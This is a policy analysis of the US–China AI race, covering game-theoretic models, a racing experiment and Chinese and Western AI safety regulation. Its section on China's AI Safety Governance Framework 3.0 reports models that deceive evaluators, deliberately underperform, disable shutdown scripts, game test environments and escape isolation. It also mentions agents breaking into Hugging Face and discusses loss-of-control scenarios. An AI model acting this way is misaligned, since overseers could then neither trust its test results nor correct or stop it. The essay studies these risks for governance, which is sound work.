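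The kind of game the United States and China are in depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to that.

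A stripped-down version shows how C changes the game. Take two equally capable states, and assume that a lone racer always wins and that the loser gets nothing. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs to one state are:

| What the state and its rival do | C = 1 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races alone | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |
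| The state holds back alone | −0.15 | −0.60 |

When a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), a state gains by racing whether or not its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4), a state that trusts its rival to hold back would rather hold back too, which makes it an assurance game. The game changes from one to the other when C is about 2.3.

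The assumption that China would be careless could mean that its leaders don't recognise the danger or that its developers are bad at managing it. For a deal, the leaders' view matters more. Suppose American leaders put C at 4 and Chinese leaders put it at 1. China would race whatever the Americans did, and the Americans would then do better to race as well. But if Chinese leaders also put C at 4, a deal could work even if Chinese companies were bad at testing their models.

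The full model also allows for one state being ahead. Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely when the two states are nearly level. With a larger gap, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance of overtaking and doesn't fear a catastrophe enough. Western opponents of a slowdown expect China to behave much like this follower. But if both states think a catastrophe would be harmful enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. A pause is also easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

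They think the perceived danger is rising, citing polls and open letters. But most of that evidence concerns researchers and the American public, so we can learn little from it about what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the paper's authors also have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### What people did in a simulated race

These models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. The study recruited 471 people through the online research platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. In the main analysis, 44% of the participants were South African and 11% Polish, and the average age was about 28.

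Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round. After round five, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

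The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People facing a 60% maximum and people facing a 90% maximum both chose unsafe development in about 56% of rounds, although the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would play more safely. A separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who would take risks in the race. The group with a 10% maximum chose unsafe development 64% of the time, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers added the group later and it had a much higher share of South Africans.

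In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The odds were between about 1.8 and 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. At 1.9 times the odds, a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development would rise to about 65%. In the planned analysis, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

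The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result barely reached statistical significance, and lost it when the researchers left out each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Players who had just made an unsafe choice didn't become safer when they were ahead.

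The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to take risks, since only a winner could suffer a setback. In reality, a state that lost control of an advanced AI system could harm everyone, including itself, whether it was ahead or behind. Two players who both chose unsafe development even earned more in each round than two who both played safe. The players were competing for a few pounds, with no law to obey, no reputation to protect and no way to talk to each other, whereas states and companies decide through committees, over years, and can negotiate.

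The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much Western racing would raise q. It does provide weak evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, and that their general appetite for risk poorly predicts how they will behave in a race. If laboratories behave similarly, a Chinese company's carelessness while trying to catch up may partly be a response to the race, and could change if the race did.

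### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing is self-defeating on the racers' own assumptions. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

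The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China didn't realise what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against. It could try to keep its project secret, but one that large would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. If China can steal American research, it keeps pace. Good security would prevent the theft but give China more reason to attack.

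They make a similar argument about loss of control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that rivals couldn't catch up, and that speed would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. A system strong enough to defeat every army could also destroy the country that built it if it escaped control. If the builders did keep control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country, so a race meant to protect democracy from China could end up destroying it in America.

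This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the dangers of a Chinese victory. It implies that r₂ in the formula is much higher than advocates of racing suppose, and that they have left out the risk of war. It is less clear how likely a war would be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn that a race could end in war, loss of control or an American defeat, but they see reasons to doubt that a rival would strike first. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed state over its data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. Rendall et al. worry more about such an attack if an AI system is visibly improving itself very fast, and they think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

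If the leader spent part of its lead on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, r₂ would hardly rise. With r₂ at 0.06 instead of 0.10, the threshold in the original example falls from 0.18 to less than 0.08, so a moderately careless China would be enough to justify racing. Rendall and colleagues answer that America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then either pressure Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable harm. America would also have to want those rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. That last point is about one government, but a plan to race now depends on whichever governments are in office when the lead exists.

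Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they doubt that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence. If they are right, w at the slow pace is lower than hawks fear. But they accept that China might start racing if it believed America was racing.

The best reply to the argument that racing is self-defeating is that China may build the system anyway, even if both countries would be better off holding back. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and it regards any Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as just as disastrous as losing control of its own. A state that cares only about its own survival will then build.

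*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes from a mathematical model that racing for a decisive advantage is the only rational strategy, even when everyone might die. It also finds that verification slows a race during development but makes the final stage less stable. This seems plausible, since a country close to finishing has the most to gain from breaking a deal and its rivals have the least time to respond. But the model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If a follower could still defend itself, as nuclear-armed states might, there would be much less reason to race.

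Katzke and Futerman's example also depends on counting every Chinese superintelligence as a total disaster. If the average Chinese outcome were less than half as bad as that, building would be the worse choice. Even an imperfect deal could also reverse the decision, if it kept the United States from building a superintelligence and brought the chance of a Chinese one below 10%.

They are probably too optimistic about how little trust a deal needs. With the payoffs they use to illustrate an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. With C at 4 in the table above, it would need to be about 63% sure. The threshold falls to 11% only if a catastrophe is roughly 25 times as bad as winning is good. That is a reasonable view of human extinction, but a government that thinks extinction unlikely, or hopes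 to survive a lesser disaster, will want much stronger evidence that its rival will hold back.

Getting that proof may be difficult. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that look different from civilian ones, but they acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or need much less computing power. A superintelligence project is also hard to distinguish from ordinary business when the companies closest to the frontier are selling general-purpose models to the public.

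Racing can reduce risk if a rival is much more dangerous, won't agree to hold back, and would gain a lot of ground from a Western slowdown. Anyone who argues for racing on safety grounds has to defend all three claims and show that racing won't make the rival even more dangerous.

The West can also try to lower q directly. Rendall and colleagues suggest giving away methods for aligning AI, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so sharing these methods doesn't require much trust. If sharing reduced q from 0.25 to 0.15 in the original example, the total risk at the slow pace would fall from 0.15 to 0.10, which is lower than the risk from racing, with or without the same help. This depends on the Chinese developers using the methods.

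## What Chinese law and technical standards require of developers

Chinese developers are more likely to use safety methods if the law requires it. China was the first country to adopt binding rules on AI, and a company can't offer a chatbot to the public there until the model has passed an assessment. But the assessment mostly covers the content the chatbot produces, and the official documents that describe AI escaping human control are guidance and carry no penalties.

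### Launching a chatbot

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services set the main obligations for a company that wants to offer a new chatbot in mainland China. The CAC issued them in 2023, and they took effect that August. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Measures work alongside GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from April 2025 that contains the detailed criteria.

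The Measures regulate how the company handles its training data and how people annotate it, such as by labelling examples for the model to learn from. Under the standard, the company must keep documents showing that its data set complies, that its annotators followed the rules, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the chatbot after launch.

The company then has to assess the model. Article 4 of the Measures requires it to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, compete fairly, respect people's rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable. The standard turns these requirements into the 31 *anquan* risks, which begin with political content, and sets numerical thresholds for some of the tests. The model's outputs must pass the company's tests for all 31 risks before the public can use the model.

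Article 17 requires the company to register with regulators any model that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which probably covers most general-purpose chatbots. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can also inspect the training data, the annotation and the algorithms. The company does much of the testing itself, but the state can check its work and refuse to register the model. Once the chatbot is running, the company must control its content, protect users, label AI-generated material and report incidents.

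GB/T 45654-2025 is officially a "recommended" standard, but a company would find it hard to ignore in practice because, according to Zhang and colleagues, both the documents and the assessment are conditions for launch.

In 2023 Chinese companies put off chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished the Measures, and released several major products once the rules were in force, according to Outlook India, which draws on Reuters. This is good evidence that the Chinese state can hold back a commercial product, but weaker evidence about dangerous models, because the rules the companies were waiting for mainly concern content.

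A model could probably pass all 31 checks and still be able to help an expert plan a serious cyberattack, because the assessment tests for prohibited or unreliable outputs, not dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harms from content and ordinary security failures and do little to prevent catastrophes.

In a February 2024 draft, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware, or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues see the draft as a precedent for adding tests for these risks. It can also be read less hopefully, because the committee had identified the risks and still left them out of the required assessment.

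### Models outside the rules

According to Zhao, the Measures apply only to companies that provide a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only in-house, or sells it only abroad, falls outside them. The duties on training data also apply only to providers of a public service, so a company that trains a model but never launches such a service has no training data duties under the Measures.

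This seriously limits how well the Interim Measures guard against loss of control. OpenAI's agents accidentally broke into Hugging Face while under evaluation. If the same accident had happened at a Chinese laboratory with a model it had not offered to the public, ordinary laws against hacking might have applied afterwards, but the Interim Measures would not have required any precautions beforehand.

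The limitation matters less while Chinese companies release their models soon after training them. But if a Chinese company reached the frontier and began to keep its best model in-house for months, as American companies do, an assessment before launch would offer less protection than it appears to, because it could come after the most dangerous period.

Open-weight models create another gap. Zhao says that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A developer might therefore be able to publish weights without completing the process, while another company using them to build a chatbot for Chinese users would have to complete it. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, describes work by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University. They found that China lacks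 adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track how they spread.

### Binding law, policy and guidance

China has published many other documents on AI risk, and their titles are a poor guide to their legal force.

| Document | Status | What it adds on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Binding since August 2023 | Assessment and registration before public launch, mainly concerning content |
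| Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force since January 2026 | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, but no new duties for developers |
| Emergency response guide | Guidance, September 2025 | Procedures for classifying and handling incidents |
| Policy on AI agents | Government policy, May 2026 | Calls for developers to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour |
| Agent safety standard | Being drafted | Would be mandatory |
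| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance, September 2026 | The fullest official account of loss of control |
| General AI law | No timetable | Scholars' drafts cover extreme risks |

The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. It brought AI into one of China's main laws, with new language on risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. It also encourages the use of AI in cyber defence, but doesn't directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks. AI Safety in China describes the amendment mainly as a signal of official priorities.

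The emergency response guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of user inputs and model outputs. TC260 modelled it on China's wider emergency system, which runs from prevention and early warning to rescue and recovery. A company that followed the guide would be better prepared for an accident, but the guide doesn't require companies to find out beforehand whether their models could cause a catastrophe.

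Chinese regulators have moved fastest on AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Early in 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national cyber emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and TC260 drafted a guide to using it safely, from installation to removal.

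In May, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a broader policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India reports that developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They must also protect agents against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say.

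These are sensible precautions, and they address loss of control much more directly than the Interim Measures do. But a requirement to improve is hard to enforce unless someone defines how much improvement is enough, and Outlook India's account mentions no pass mark or penalty. The mandatory agent-safety standard might set both. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. For now, developers have two practice guides, neither of them mandatory. TC260 released one on deploying and using agents in July, and put one on developing them out for consultation in September.

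Plans for a general AI law are much less advanced. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed AI legislation in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, but the national legislature had not passed such a law when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026. So far the government has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws.

Two groups of scholars have written their own drafts to try to fill the gap. One, led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants developers to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The other, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, wants rules on extreme risks that include technical standards and accountability. According to *AI Safety in China*, these proposals make it more likely that a future law would cover extreme risks,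 though it is unclear whether or when there will be one. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* was still covering drafts by experts.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a new version of its AI safety framework every September since 2024. The English text of the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), says the committee wanted to promote consensus and coordinated efforts on AI safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use, and wider effects on society. TC260 put loss of control in the last group and said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.

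In version 2.0 (2025), TC260 added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also turned the general advice of 2024 into more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. For example, a developer should be able to restore an earlier version of a model, and an operator should keep logs. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

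Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The biggest change for the debate about Chinese carelessness is that TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control as only a future scenario, and describes things that models have reportedly already done.

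TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. The committee does not estimate when that might happen.

In a more detailed passage on deception, TC260 warns that a model pursuing a task may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. Citing industry reports, it describes models that recognised they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, and others that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working.

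TC260 also describes models that, to get better scores, exploited weaknesses in their test environments, broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. The committee doesn't name a company, but the description closely matches OpenAI's accident in July. TC260 adds that such behaviour casts doubt on safety tests, because evaluators can't rely on results that the model has manipulated.

These passages show a clear understanding of the dangers that worry Western laboratories. They are evidence against the claim that Chinese regulators don't recognise the risk of loss of control, but weaker evidence about developers, who may never have read them.

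TC260's priorities also differ from those of a typical Western safety framework. It calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), but also describes preventing risks as the starting point and goal of governance. Its list of risks inherent in AI includes certain countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A Western reader would probably call that a trade dispute, but *anquan* covers it.

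Some of the practical advice is in the appendices. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes a scheme in which every agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve high-risk actions, and an organisation that retires an agent must cancel the agent's credentials and clear up any processes still running. Version 3.0 also has five grades of risk and a plan for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new technology under supervision.

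TC260, which writes technical standards, issued the framework as guidance, so ignoring its advice is not in itself illegal. Zhao notes that the framework asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to be present during training.

The guidance can still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. TC260 can also turn parts of it into national standards, which industries then use to develop more detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought version 2.0 might preview both standards and regulations. The agent-safety standard will be an early test of whether the guidance becomes binding, because it could make some of the advice on loss of control compulsory.

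### The missing duties

No Chinese rule described by Zhang and colleagues requires developers to test models for catastrophic capabilities. Zhang and colleagues recommend extending the existing process to cover these capabilities. The documents a company keeps before launch would include a safety framework that sets several thresholds above the current model's abilities and lists the precautions the company would take at each. The assessment would include tests for catastrophic risks, such as those the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds or require particular safeguards at fixed levels.

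This would be a modest legal change, but it would still leave out models that never reach the Chinese public unless lawmakers also changed the scope of the rules. The paper was written by advocates of safety frameworks, who have some reason to emphasise the gap, but its account of the current rules fits with Zhao's.

The documents China has published since that paper don't close the gap. Version 3.0 of the framework and the new guides on agents are guidance. The mandatory standard is unfinished, and a standard for agents might do little to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called for the group to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's April list of priorities includes agent safety and guardrails, but doesn't explicitly include tests for catastrophic capabilities.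 Officials may see the danger as distant. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Chinese law also gives outside evaluators no continuing role while a company trains a model. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but an inspector who looks only at these could miss a dangerous ability that appears unexpectedly during training. Under Amodei's proposal, by contrast, an independent evaluator would have the access of an employee and could check whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold.

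The state may have more influence over developers than the written rules suggest. Companies delayed their chatbots in 2023 before the Measures took effect, so they sometimes act on what they expect a regulator to want. Perhaps the CAC could get a laboratory to test its models for biological weapons risks, or to stop a training run, without a new law. But informal pressure would be hard for foreigners to verify, and officials could quietly drop it if their priorities changed, so it would be a poor basis for conditional restraint.

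### European and American law

Western laws deal with catastrophic risk more directly, although most of them are very new.

| Law | Duty concerning catastrophic risk | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have binding duties. They can show compliance through a voluntary code, which requires a safety framework before release and further evaluations at set points. | Under the code, two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches | These duties have applied since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
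| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

On paper, this supports the comparative version of the assumption. A large Californian developer must have a plan for catastrophic risk and follow it, whereas a Chinese developer can launch a chatbot in China without one. California's SB 53 also applies to developers of frontier models rather than providers of services to the public, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a model in-house.

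The Western advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. The California and New York laws let developers set their own thresholds, and unlike China, neither state requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, small sums for the companies concerned. Neither the United States nor China requires embedded evaluators. The United States also has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and Congress could still override the state laws.

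European law covers companies that offer models on the European market, wherever they are based, so a Chinese developer with a powerful enough model there has the same duties as an American one. Those duties could include planning for catastrophic risks, which the company would not have to do to launch the same model in China.

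## What Chinese leaders and agencies want from AI safety

China's binding AI rules focus on content partly because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes them. The CAC polices what people in China read and say online, and the China Media Project places it directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department. Its main job includes stopping chatbots from giving forbidden answers about Taiwan, but the police or the health authorities are at least as responsible for stopping them from helping someone make a pathogen. Several other agencies also have a say in AI policy, and they want different things from it.

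### Control and growth

The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, treats AI largely as a weapon that enemies might use against the country. Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reports that the ministry told the public malicious actors could use AI to fabricate disinformation, steal data and incite ideological confrontation. Cai reported in the South China Morning Post that an earlier warning covered data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation.

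The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) have more reason to care about growth. The main policy for AI-driven growth is the "AI+" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life. The plan's six areas are science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation (Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). The government wants AI to reach the whole of society by 2035, according to *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (Vesti.bg, 2026), a Bulgarian article based on Newsweek's reporting.

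Support for control and support for growth overlap among the agencies. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, promised that China would keep prioritizing AI development from 2026 to 2030. The NDRC and MIIT joined the CAC in issuing the May 2026 policy on AI agents, which names loss of control as a risk.

Adoption gives officials some reason to care about safety, because factories don't want an agent that deletes their production data. It gives them much less reason to pay for tests of dangers that have not yet harmed any customers.

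Political control may also use up effort that could go into such tests. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese laboratories must meet so many official requirements that they do little voluntary testing for frontier risks. American laboratories have had few requirements and have put more work into voluntary tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese companies also have far less money and fewer staff. But if Sheehan is right, regulators could get more testing for severe risks by changing what they require, without requiring more in total.

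*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) gives another reason why officials put adoption first. Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself, but they have limited computing power and think it is a long way from the point where it might run out of control. Policymakers seem to agree, so they concentrate on supply chains and on getting businesses to use AI. A government with this view has less reason to race towards superintelligence or to prepare for it. In September 2026, however, TC260 warned that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, which suggests that at least some officials now see the danger as closer.

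### Xi on human control

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has asked for both fast development and control. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He also wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own technology and put practical applications first.

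CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) covers Xi Jinping's keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. A commentary in the Jewish World Review notes that Xi called that month for AI to stay "always under human control" and objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept". The second remark is a complaint about foreign restrictions on Chinese technology.

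"Control" is nearly as ambiguous as *anquan*. Chinese leaders had said for years that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, thought the context suggested they meant national security and China's sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of the systems. Chinese writers also have no established definition of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

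Xi's newer phrase is harder to explain as a point about sovereignty, because a model that an American company fully controls is still under human control. The phrase is therefore modest evidence that the party's top leaders worry about AI escaping its operators' control, but it doesn't show how much growth Xi would give up to prevent that.

### The state security minister's list

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a much more detailed essay on 13 September 2026 in a magazine that the CAC runs. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) and Vesti.bg give the dangers in roughly this order:

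1. Hostile forces could use generated text, images and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and attack critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies can use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information.
4. Other countries restrict exports of advanced technology in the name of national security.
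5. AI is developing faster than laws and regulators can adapt.
6. Algorithms increasingly affect how accurate military strikes are, and perhaps who wins battles.

Loss of control is not one of the six. Chen wrote about the most capable models mainly as foreign weapons. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to Chinese infrastructure. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that he sees AI risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

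This is strong evidence about the ministry's priorities but weaker evidence about the government's, because an intelligence chief can be expected to write about subversion and spies. Chen's earlier essay on threats to China in general, published in April 2026, also listed foreign-backed subversion first, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). The order of the other five dangers doesn't reveal much either, since few security ministers would consider warfare, which comes last, the least of the six.

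Other officials had different worries that month. CNA reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The day after Chen's essay appeared, TC260 published its new framework, which discusses deceptive models at length. The magazine and TC260 both come under the CAC, so priorities differ even within one regulator.

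Chen's proposals are more useful for safety than his list of dangers. He wants a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and laws that cover research and development as well as use. Current rules mostly leave out models that a company never offers to the public. A law on research could cover them, but whether it addressed loss of control would depend on what it required developers to look for.

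Officials have said less about AI and weapons of mass destruction. According to AI Safety in China, a November 2025 white paper on arms control appears to be the first central government policy document to highlight the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals. The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats don't mention dangers from AI, although Chinese agencies have discussed some of these dangers elsewhere.

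Sheehan has tentatively suggested that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about terrorists using AI to make such weapons because they don't see China as a main target of foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, formerly the senior China director at the US National Security Council, told him this was "a bad take", because the party sees itself as under siege and plans obsessively for the worst. Gewirtz thinks Chinese officials have instead doubted that AI adds much to what terrorists can already do. His explanation is more hopeful for safety, because test results could change the officials' minds.

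### How a government think tank ranked the risks

The clearest official reasoning about priorities comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT that helps write standards and evaluate models. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report that sorts risks by how severe and likely the harm would be and how mature the technology is.

CAICT rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority, because they do limited harm but are likely and involve technology already in use. It rated loss of control over human-level AI medium-low. CAICT accepted that the harm would be very severe, but thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

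Low likelihood alone can't justify a low ranking, because an accident that is a hundred times less likely than another but ten thousand times as bad still has a hundred times the expected harm. Immature technology may also be a reason to start early, since reliable methods of control could take years to develop. CAICT's ranking makes more sense as advice on what regulators can usefully do this year than as an estimate of how much each danger matters.

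The ranking probably has support beyond the think tank. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the four authors' affiliations include MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It also reports that CAICT narrowed its own safety tests. The April 2024 tests covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the update for early 2025 covered only hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact).

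CAICT has put more work into the risk of cyberattacks, and its 2025 report includes misuse tests on 15 Chinese coding models. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, says Chinese officials have also drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code.

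CAICT wrote its report before Anthropic's Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its view that loss of control is unlikely in the near term may be out of date. If CAICT ranks loss of control higher in its next report, that would be good evidence that Chinese officials respond to new information about the danger.

### The experts who work on severe risks

China has a small community of experts who take catastrophic risks seriously, and many of them have good access to the government. Their most visible institution is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

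*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions. The association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but unlike them, it does not seem designed to test models. The word "network" in its Chinese name is more accurate, because CnAISDA links people who already work at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and elsewhere.

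The China AI Safety and Development Association had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website in October 2025, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). An official at the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs the association, but Singer and colleagues think this backing stems mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. The lack of a Chinese-language website also suggests that the association is not trying very hard to influence Chinese companies.

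In 2024, party leaders called for an "AI safety supervision system" in the decision of the Third Plenum, a major party meeting. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project saw this as the first time such a high-level document had used "AI safety" to mean public safety rather than acceptable content. Many observers then expected a Chinese testing institute but got CnAISDA, which Elmgren and colleagues call more of an "engagement platform". They note that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have assessed the frontier risks of Chinese and foreign models. Concordia also runs a platform for monitoring such risks, according to AI Safety in China. But in September 2026 Chen was still asking for a state supervision platform.

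The experts' influence on technical standards is easier to see. Zhou Bowen, one of CnAISDA's listed leaders, chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, which ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* calls arguably the most consequential AI safety body in the country. This influence seems to belong to individual scientists and officials rather than to CnAISDA, and they would keep it if the association closed. TC260 had already included loss of control in its first framework in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA existed.

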